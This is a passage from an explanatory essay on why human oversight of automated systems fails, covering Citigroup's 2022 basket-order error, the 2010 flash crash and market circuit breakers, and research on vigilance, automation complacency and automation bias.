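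The window let the trader either override the soft warnings or cancel everything. The trader overrode them without scrolling down. A final confirmation window then showed 291 remaining orders with a total value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Both regulators rightly criticise the design of the warning window, but design is a weaker explanation for the final click. The confirmation showed a single total, about 3,400 times what the trader intended. The trader was also under no time pressure from the machine, because no order could reach the market without the trader's approval. Taking another ten minutes to read the figures would not have caused any losses from the error.

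Earlier incidents suggest that traders had become used to dismissing these windows. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a warning that turned out to matter, and said that problems with market data and price limits often triggered it. The Prudential Regulation Authority also cites an internal audit from that year, which found that nobody was monitoring whether overrides in this order system were appropriate. Neither regulator establishes whether habit explains what the 2022 trader did.

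### How $444 billion became $1.4 billion

Most of the basket never traded, in large part because of automatic limits. The FCA traces the basket through Citigroup's systems as follows.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Rejected by hard limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
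| Not accepted by that system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the algorithm for sale | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Orders worth $196 billion left the order system, which is the figure the Prudential Regulation Authority gives. The trading system did not accept seven of those orders, worth $7 billion, because data was missing or the relevant markets were closed for the holiday, so the FCA gives $189 billion.

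The algorithm then limited the damage because it sold slowly. The trader had chosen one that splits an order into smaller orders and spreads them over the rest of the day, roughly in line with the usual volume of trading. In just under 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. The sales still coincided with a sharp fall in European markets, and within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close.

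### Two monitoring teams

In the first six seconds of the trade, Citigroup's trading system generated 284 alerts, one for each order it received, because each order was worth more than $25 million. The team that normally watched for such alerts was on scheduled leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the trade, it had handed this job over to a desk that mainly looked after orders from outside clients.

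The covering desk did not act on any of the 284 alerts. When the market fell, it took questions from clients, phoned other desks in the firm and consulted news services to find out why. The explanation was on the staff's own monitoring system, which, the Prudential Regulation Authority notes, linked all the alerts to a single desk and trader.

Another team watched for signs of a disorderly market. The trading system produced 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team's software filtered out all but eight. The team saw those eight and e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

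Filtering is a natural response to alarm floods like the one that overwhelmed the operators at Milford Haven. At Citigroup, it removed 97% of the suspension alerts, and with them the evidence that the problem was much bigger than a few odd orders. The monitoring team got too few warnings about the trade that morning, while the trader got too many at once.

The trader found the mistake while checking something else. At 9:07 they opened a risk screen to confirm that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. They expected to see that Citigroup had a $1.075 billion position that would gain if share prices rose, but the screen showed an $800 million position that would gain if prices fell. It was mostly in European shares and growing quickly. The trader returned to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30.

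Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million per minute of trading. If the trader had looked at the risk screen half an hour later, the first warning anyone received would probably have been the monitoring team's e-mail, which the receiving desk did not answer.

### Limits and people

The two firms failed at different steps. Knight's staff detected the problem almost at once, then spent most of 45 minutes on diagnosis and a harmful repair. At Citigroup, nobody detected the error for more than ten minutes, but once the trader saw the position, he or she diagnosed the problem, decided what to do and acted in three and a half minutes. The trader knew which order to look for and had both the authority and a command to cancel it. At Knight's average rate of loss, a response that fast would still have cost about $36 million. Citigroup's trader had time for several attempts only because the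 algorithm was selling slowly.

In both firms, the people who received the most useful warnings were badly placed to use them. Knight's e-mails went to staff who had no duty to read them. Citigroup's 284 alerts went to a desk that was covering for another team. The trader, who could have cancelled the basket immediately, did not hear about them.

The automatic limits at Citigroup had an advantage over the alerts about large orders because they worked even if nobody responded. The covering desk neglected both. Orders kept trading when it ignored the alerts, but a suspended order stayed stopped until somebody released it.

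However, limits catch only what their designers chose to measure. Citigroup's hard limits rejected any single order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. They did not cap the combined value of the orders, so 291 orders worth a total of $196 billion could pass. The firm's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, and by the time of the incident it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concludes that the same control in London would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the incident.

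Knight also had automatic stops in other parts of the firm. It shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a set amount. After another system lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by quoting prices based on test data, Knight changed that system to stop quoting after a trade. SMARS had no equivalent, although an SEC rule already required firms to have automatic limits on their total exposure. SMARS did limit how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening auction, including the 212 orders.

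Even with a limit on the whole basket, the trader's judgement would still have been needed. The limit was $4 billion, nearly 70 times the size of the intended trade, presumably because the desk sometimes had good reason to make very large trades. A basket 50 times too big would have come to $2.9 billion and stayed under the limit. Only the trader knew that the right figure was $58 million, and the trader eventually found the error by comparing a number on a screen with what they expected.

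People also have to maintain the limits. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order when the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. At 15%, the control suspended eight of the mistaken orders. The FCA says it would have suspended more at 5%.

A limit can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off a check in an order router because another system already performed it. Because of a software bug, this also disabled several other controls, including one that blocked duplicate orders. Four months later the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the staff monitoring the algorithm did not see the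 problem because the control that should have notified them was off. The exchange noticed it at 14:27. Citigroup's IT staff got approval from the trading desk and had cancelled the parent order by hand by 14:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

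## What could people do when a whole market fell in minutes?

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, almost the whole US stock market fell and recovered within about half an hour. The main share indices, already down more than 4% that day, lost another 5–6% in a few minutes and then regained most of it. Knight and Citigroup each had one system or order to stop, but no single firm could have stopped this crash by switching something off, because prices came from thousands of programs and people at competing firms, all reacting to one another.

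The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, jointly wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

### A sale with no price limit

At 2:32 pm in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company wanted to protect its large portfolio of shares against a fall in value. The staff report does not name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) says the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. Waddell said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract and had not meant to disrupt the market.

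The company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year, using a combination of manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May it used a single algorithm, which aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

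Under such a rule, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells about 900 in the next. If 50,000 change hands, it sells 4,500. This makes sense when high volume means there are many buyers. But if two firms pass the same 100 contracts back and forth 50 times, volume rises by 5,000 and the algorithm sells another 450, although neither firm has bought anything it means to keep.

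### The fall and the five-second pause

Buyers were already scarce when the sale began. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled the markets, and standing orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and hold positions briefly, probably bought many of the first contracts. Together these firms seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon began selling too.

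| Time (pm) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%; high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses trading in the E-mini |
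| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:45–3:00 | Some individual shares and funds collapse, then recover |
| 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

When the pause began, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts. The fund company still had about 40,000 to sell.

The pause came from stop logic, a feature of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's trading system. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In a fast fall, one such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), stop logic pauses trading when the latest price would start a chain of these orders that would move the E-mini by more than 6 points, or about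 0.6% at the time. The exchange's computer acts before the chain runs, as it had several times during the 2008 financial crisis.

Five seconds is far too short for a person to find out why a market is falling. The buy orders that arrived during the pause must have come mostly from programs, or from people who had already decided to buy. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with the rally that followed. The timing fits, but prices might have turned soon anyway, since the E-mini had fallen sharply in minutes without new bad news. The fund company's algorithm kept selling for another five minutes while prices rose, so the market could absorb its orders once buyers had returned.

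### When firms handed control back to people

Many shares fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover. Market makers, the firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved past a set threshold, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation before restarting them. This is the trading equivalent of a trip followed by a manual restart. Many of these systems paused at nearly the same time, at about 2:45.

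Staff then had to work out, all at the same time, whether the prices were real or a data error, how much the firm had already lost, how close it was to its risk limits, and whether its computers could cope with the volume. Because many kinds of security were falling together, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

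Each firm had good reason to be cautious, because a fall caused by a disaster looks much like one caused by buyers leaving. But every firm that withdrew left fewer buyers for everyone else. A chemical plant's automatic shutdown is useful because engineers have chosen a state in which the plant is safe. A market maker may protect itself by stopping trading, but the market becomes unsafe if they all stop.

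Sell orders kept arriving, including many stop-loss orders from small investors. When there were no genuine buyers, the exchanges' computers matched some of these orders with stub quotes, which are placeholder prices, such as one cent, that market makers post only because they must quote a price at all times. Some buyers, finding no genuine sellers, paid as much as $100,000 for a share. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold for within 10% of their 2:40 value.

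Prices became orderly again as firms checked their data and systems and returned to the market. According to the CFTC and SEC, people both removed buyers from the market and brought them back about 15 minutes later. This account relies heavily on interviews with the firms, which had an interest in describing their withdrawal as prudent. It is also hard to separate the effect of the automatic pauses from the effect of staff then deciding to stay out.

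### Cancelling trades after the close

With time to deliberate that evening, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade made at 60% or more away from its 2:40 price. This covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. It protected investors who had sold good shares for a cent, but someone who had sold a $100 share for $41 had to accept the loss.

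Fear of cancelled trades may also have made the crash worse. Traders told the regulators' staff that they were cautious partly because exchanges might cancel some of their trades and leave the rest standing. Suppose a firm bought a $100 share for $35 during the crash and sold it a minute later for $55. The exchange cancelled the purchase because it was 65% below the earlier price, but let the sale stand because it was only 45% below. The firm then had to buy a replacement for about $100, which turned a $20 profit into a $45 loss. A firm that foresaw this would have been less willing to buy while prices were falling.

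CME Group, the futures exchange operator, testified a few days after the crash that it had not cancelled or repriced any trades.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group objected to how prominently the staff report featured the fund company's sale. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and the company sold more than half of them while the market was rising. The company accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the pause, when the market fell most steeply.

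These figures are consistent with the staff report, which says that the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. But a share of total volume is a poor measure of the pressure on prices when traders are passing many of the same contracts back and forth. The staff report also gives separate figures for fundamental traders, who want to build up or reduce a position rather than trade in and out. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm's 35,000, sales would have been roughly 45,000, slightly less than purchases. This does not prove that the sale caused the crash, because other people might have behaved differently without it, but the sale looks much more important than the 5% figure suggests.

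Many people blamed high-frequency traders instead. Early slides for *The Flash Crash*, a study of E-mini trading, cite a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the primary contributors to the day's volatility. In the published version, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared records of every E-mini trade that day with those of the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This counts against the idea that these firms' programs suddenly went wrong. However, quickly reselling whatever one has just bought can be harmless on a normal day but add to selling pressure when there are few other buyers. The finding also covers only the futures market, while the mass withdrawals described above were in shares.

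In 2015 the CFTC added another explanation to the dispute by charging Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. Large sham sell orders make other traders think many people want to sell. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's program ran for more than two hours before the crash and applied close to $200 million of downward pressure. In 2016 a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders on several days, including 6 May.

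A legal commentary, FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, argues that Sarao's conduct that day did not cause the crash, because he did the same thing thousands of times. That shows spoofing was not enough to cause a crash by itself, but it could still have contributed in a market that was already short of buyers. The fund company could make the same defence, since its earlier sale was at least as large and caused no crash. Most plausibly, several things that the market could tolerate separately happened together when there were few buyers.

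Years later, regulators and economists were still arguing about what caused the fall, even with complete trading records. Traders had four and a half minutes between the start of the steep fall and the pause, and if the CFTC is right, some of the sell orders on their screens were fake. They could not have reliably diagnosed the cause in that time, but the exchange's five-second pause did not depend on a diagnosis.

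### How circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that pauses trading automatically after a large price move. US stock markets had one in 2010, but it was not triggered during that year's crash. It required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and after 2:30 pm even a fall that large would not have stopped trading.

The New York Stock Exchange also had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a share when the price moved sharply, but the same shares traded on many other venues. Nomura's *Flash Crash Retrospective* (2011) reports that those venues did not slow down with it and saw unreasonable price moves. According to the CFTC and SEC's preliminary report, some people thought the slowdown had made things worse by sending sell orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

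Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses that would apply to a share wherever it traded. According to the preliminary report, the pauses were meant to give buyers and sellers, "both manual and automated", time to come forward. Limit up-limit down, a system Nomura had recommended, later replaced these pauses. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for large companies, and prevents trades outside it. If the average is $100, nobody can sell for less than $95. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule pauses the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day.

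The bands should prevent sales at one cent, which reduces the need to cancel trades later. They do not oblige anyone to buy.

### More than a thousand pauses in one day

The new system faced its hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after Chinese shares fell. Limit up-limit down paused trading more than a thousand times that day in fewer than 500 securities, many of which were paused more than once. Most of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

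A market maker values such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. If some of those shares have not opened or have paused, the market maker has to guess the fund's value, and will probably offer a low price or none. When a paused fund reopened at too low a price, the system set the new band around that price, and the fund could pause again as its price recovered.

Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders* reports how the industry explained that morning's events to an SEC advisory committee. Stacey Cunningham, then chief operating officer of NYSE Group, said market orders had risen sixfold in the first half hour while market makers were withdrawing. A market order is an instruction to trade at whatever price is available, so an investor who sends one cannot reject a bad price. Many speakers blamed these orders for the imbalance. They were probably partly right, but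 exchanges also had an interest in blaming their customers' orders rather than their own trading pauses.

The pauses in 2015 lasted five minutes, 60 times longer than the one that preceded the recovery in 2010, yet buyers did not reliably return. The 2010 pause was in the E-mini, a single product that many firms can price in an instant. In 2015 people had time to think about hundreds of funds but lacked the prices needed to value them.

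### Selling before the doors close

Pauses might also do harm by bringing selling forward. If the market is down 6% and investors expect trading to stop at 7%, anyone who needs cash that day has a reason to sell immediately. Their sales then push the market to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best-known example is from China in January 2016. A new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, the market fell 5%, paused, and reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening. The regulator then suspended the rule. After each pause, investors knew that another 2% fall would prevent them from selling until the next day, so they had a reason to sell quickly. But many may have wanted to sell anyway, and nobody can test what would have happened on those days without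 the rule.

The US experience is less alarming. On 9 March 2020, early in the pandemic, the S&P 500 fell 7% soon after the opening and the whole market paused. The index closed down 7.6%, so it neither collapsed nor recovered after the pause. Markets Media's *Stock Swoon Tests Market Structure* quotes some observers who thought the pause unnecessary. It also describes how Xetra, a German trading system, switches to an auction instead, collecting orders for a while and then trading them together at one price. Investors can still trade, so they have less reason to rush.

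These cases suggest that pauses mainly give people time. People can use their judgement again only if the pause is long enough for them to check what has happened and the information they need is available during it. There is a real risk that traders will sell earlier when a long closure is near and predictable, but the evidence that this is common is weak.

### Pauses in 2024 and 2025

Circuit breakers can also stop a market that is moving for a good reason. On 9 April 2025 President Trump announced a pause in new tariffs, and US share prices jumped. Interactive Brokers reports that Velocity Logic, CME's successor to stop logic, paused trading in share index futures several times after the announcement. The cause of the rise was known, and there was no error to correct. The pauses gave traders a moment to revise their prices, but a rule that measures only how far and how fast a price moves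 will stop trading whether or not the rise is justified.

The better-documented case is from 3 June 2024, when the circuit breaker's data appears to have been wrong. The Consolidated Tape Association, which runs the shared price feed for shares listed in New York, had a problem with the limit up-limit down bands between 9:30 and 10:27 am. Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* quotes the association's statement that a new software release may have caused the problem and that the faulty bands may have affected shares that paused during that time. Calm, well-informed market makers would not have been enough to reopen those shares.

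The CTA solved the problem by switching to a second data centre that still ran the previous version of the software. At Knight, by contrast, going back to the old version had made matters worse. Trading in the affected shares resumed shortly before noon, and the New York Stock Exchange began reviewing the morning's trades.

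## Why do trained people miss the failures of systems that usually work?

The people in the earlier cases overlooked 97 e-mails, 284 alerts and an alarm about a filling drum. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that the job itself makes such misses likely, though carelessness might account for any one of them. About 1,800 scholarly works had cited her short paper by late 2016, according to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017).

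### Bainbridge's argument

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. Operators keep the rest, which mostly means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process, enough knowledge to work out what is wrong, and an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing.
3. People acquire and keep all of these by running the process themselves, which the machine now does.
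4. A takeover comes when something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary running.
5. Monitoring does not fill the gap, because people cannot keep watching closely for something that almost never happens.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives operators a task "which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already running the process.

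Bainbridge's argument depends mostly on the claim that people keep these abilities only by using them. An experienced operator moving a process to a new setting, such as a higher temperature, makes few adjustments, and the temperature rises smoothly. A novice turns the heat up too far, then down too far, and the temperature swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a computer do this may have lost the skill, and will find out during an emergency. The swings are then hard to interpret, because either the fault or the operator's own corrections could be causing them. The studies Bainbridge cites here compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so her claim that operators lose the skill by only watching is an inference, though a reasonable one.

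Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way. Bainbridge compared it to a school subject someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. In 1983, former manual operators were still monitoring the new automated plants, and she reported a concern that these plants depended on skills later operators would never acquire.

An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing lately. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has had no reason to follow it closely must learn this after the alarm sounds, and Bridges's recommended minimum for a response from the control room is only 5 minutes.

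Monitoring is harder still when the machine is better at the task than its supervisor. If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors faster than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may have no good basis even for that.

A control loop can also hide the fault it is compensating for. Suppose the solvent tank described earlier springs a slow leak. As the level starts to fall, the controller opens the inlet valve further, which keeps the level on the screen steady. The operator sees nothing wrong until the leak exceeds what a fully open valve can supply and the level drops. Strauch describes a similar case on a Boeing 747 that had lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot steered harder and harder against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, sounded an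 alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the water.

### Fewer accidents, worse takeovers

Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, concludes that the problems Bainbridge described remain unresolved. He also reports that accidents in aviation, chemical refining and nuclear power have become less frequent. The United States had two or three major airline accidents a year when her paper appeared, but by 2017 it had gone four years without a fatal commercial jet accident. He credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight and better training.

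Accidents can become rarer even while people get worse at taking over. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its supervisors prevent an accident 90 times, leaving 10 accidents. Engineers then cut the failures to 10 a year, but the supervisors, now out of practice, prevent an accident only 6 times, leaving 4. A falling accident rate therefore doesn't refute Bainbridge, and her argument doesn't show that automation makes plants more dangerous.

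### Out of practice or out of touch?

One accident that Strauch helped to investigate closely resembles the takeover Bainbridge predicted. The captain and staff captain of a cruise ship carrying 4,454 people switched on an automatic navigation system and entered the wrong sea conditions. The ship began to wander. When alarms indicated that it had reached its turning limit, the officers raised the limit, which allowed larger turns. About 17 minutes after switching the system on, they handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. The turns soon grew, so the second mate switched the system off and steered by hand, as operators learn to do when automation behaves strangely, but his corrections made the swings larger. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

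Lost skill may not have been to blame. The second mate did not know about the settings and had been in charge for only a few minutes, so he would have lacked an accurate picture of the situation even if he had steered by hand every day.

Experiments can separate these explanations better than accidents can. Wickens and Kessel, whose work Strauch summarises, found that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one, probably because they noticed when the system stopped responding as expected. But Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand only when they had a single control loop to manage, and did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Manual control can leave too little attention for other tasks.

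Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator where that is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. She considered it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators would get the least practice on the job.

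Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that engineers are wrong to treat variation in how people work as a defect, because improvisation keeps imperfect designs running. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before every operation because they could not otherwise follow rapid changes in a patient's blood pressure. This is a good reason not to judge supervisors by their misses alone, but it doesn't explain why the same capable people sometimes overlook a plainly visible fault.

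### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, airborne radar observers spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed signals more often as a watch went on, according to *Workload Transition*, a report from the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth aimed to find the best length for a shift.

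Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock-like display for two hours. Its pointer moved one step every second, but at irregular intervals it jumped two steps, and the volunteers had to respond whenever they saw this happen. In results he published in 1948, they missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals during a watch the vigilance decrement.

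At the end of two hours, Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps they were watching for. Bainbridge therefore overstates his finding when she cites him for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. But missing about one signal in four is still a poor result for a safeguard. Most of the decline came early, so cutting a shift from two hours to one would have helped little.

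The double steps on Mackworth's clock came about 24 times an hour, whereas a dangerous fault in a control room may come once a year, so an operator has much less reason to expect one. But a double step was over almost at once, while a rising tank level stays on the screen for an hour and gives the operator many chances to notice it. The miss rate on the clock is therefore a poor guide to the share of real faults that operators miss.

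It is also hard to keep operators alert by giving them more to do. Plants sometimes require operators to log their readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Another common suggestion is to add artificial signals, but she warns against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. She proposes leaving detection to automatic alarms, but someone must still notice when the alarm system fails.

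### Checking less because the machine is usually right

People also miss failures when they are busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught was constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

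After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied. For some of them, the routine was consistently poor, so its predictability may have mattered more than its quality. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the monitoring task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied, so boredom can't explain the result. When people had other tasks as well, they seem to have moved their attention to the ones that visibly needed it.

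The usual name for this is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Moray and Inagaki object that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch should look most often at the ones most likely to go wrong, and only rarely at one that almost never fails. The operator may then miss its failures despite dividing their attention as well as possible.

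Suppose that checking a computer's diagnosis takes a minute, costs a plant $100 in delay, and always reveals an error. If the computer is wrong once in 1,000 times and a wrong diagnosis costs $50,000, each check saves an average of $50, which is less than the delay costs, so skipping it is sensible. If a wrong diagnosis costs $5 million, each check saves an average of $5,000 and skipping it is complacent, even though the operator's behaviour looks the same. The 1993 experiment shows that people could have caught more failures, but it doesn't establish that they should have checked more, because extra checking might have made them worse at the tracking and fuel-management tasks.

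Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured checking more directly, in a simulated process plant. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used essentially the same task. The plant is the life-support system of a space capsule, which automatically controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a valve sticks or a sensor fails, an automated aid raises an alarm and proposes a diagnosis. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then shows its reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses, and researchers can see from the clicks which of these an operator skipped.

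When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about five of the 24 participants (21%) in the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey accepted it. In a companion experiment with another 24 participants, reported by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 75% did. These are examples of automation bias, which means acting on an automated recommendation, or on the absence of one, against other available evidence. The gap between the two results suggests that the rate depends heavily on the details of the experiment, so neither figure is a good estimate for a real plant.

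Most of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not checked it properly. From a second experiment of their own, Manzey and colleagues identify two other errors. Some people see the contradictory reading but discount it, while others open the right reading but do not take in what it shows. Because of this second error, auditors cannot treat a record that the operator opened the right screen as proof that they checked anything. The same error might also explain how a trader at Citigroup could click "OK" on a window that showed $196 billion.

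Experiencing failures helps people supervise an aid, but they may learn to watch only for the kind of failure they experienced. Participants in the 2008 experiment who had seen the aid fail during training checked it more carefully than those who had not. In the companion experiment, Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience alarms that failed to sound and only told others that failures might occur. Those who experienced the failures became better at catching faults the alarm had missed but no better at checking the aid's diagnoses, apparently because they had learned to distrust only the alarm.

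These experiments are more encouraging than the best-known review of the subject, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). It concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The experiments fit these conclusions if experiencing a failure reduces the problem without removing it. Ordinary practice with a reliable system might even make complacency worse, because it mostly teaches people that checking is unnecessary.

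Experts can make this error in real operations. Airline pilots learn to monitor airspeed from their earliest flights, but Strauch describes three crashes between 1984 and 2013 in which crews left the speed to an automatic throttle and did not notice that the speed was wrong. One aircraft touched down 30 knots too fast in New York and ran off the runway. Another slowed to 107 knots instead of 144 while approaching Amsterdam. In the third crash, at San Francisco, the throttle had not malfunctioned but had entered a mode that no longer controlled the speed, and the only cue was a small change on a display. Three crashes in about 30 years are very few compared with the number of landings, so we can infer little from them about how often pilots make this error.

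### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people check less as the machine does more, highly automated systems should perform better when the automation works and worse when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) examined this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They compared systems by degree of automation, which is higher if the machine does more of a given function or also takes on later functions in the sequence from gathering information to carrying out a decision.

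Onnasch and colleagues found that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because, as Strauch explains, a taller tree does more damage when it falls. The harm seemed most likely once the machine began to select actions as well as analyse information.

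An experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, found this pattern among pilots. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or tail, and the pilot has to identify which and respond correctly. One aid indicated where the ice was, and a more automated one also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, often because they followed the advice even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently. Performance dropped more with the aid that recommended a response.

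Results on the degree of automation are less consistent. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students between manual work and three aids of increasing automation. Only the most automated aid caused problems when it failed and the students had to return to manual work, but automation bias appeared with all three aids and did not depend on the degree of automation. Lorenz and others had earlier found that people recovered better after using an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than after using one that only gave advice. The people with a veto also spent more time checking. But they had a fixed interval in which to use it, so the two groups were under different time pressure and the comparison is hard to interpret.

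Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict what happens in real control rooms. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should study complex work directly instead of extrapolating from simpler tasks. They did not find the trade-off when they studied licensed operators in realistic nuclear simulators. Wickens and co-authors replied to them. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) had already defended the trade-off against another critic, Kaber, who questioned its usefulness to designers.

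The dispute is hard to settle because a convincing test must surprise experienced operators with the failure of a system they have come to trust. Licensed operators are scarce, and each can be surprised only once or twice before they start to expect it, so a study may be too small to detect a real effect. Students who have used a simulator for a few hours are a poor substitute because they lack the procedures, colleagues and years of practice that might protect a licensed crew. The evidence for the trade-off is fairly strong in simplified tasks, and the icing experiment with pilots suggests that it is not confined to students. But nobody has shown how large it is for an expert crew in a complex plant.

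### Why people learn to dismiss warnings

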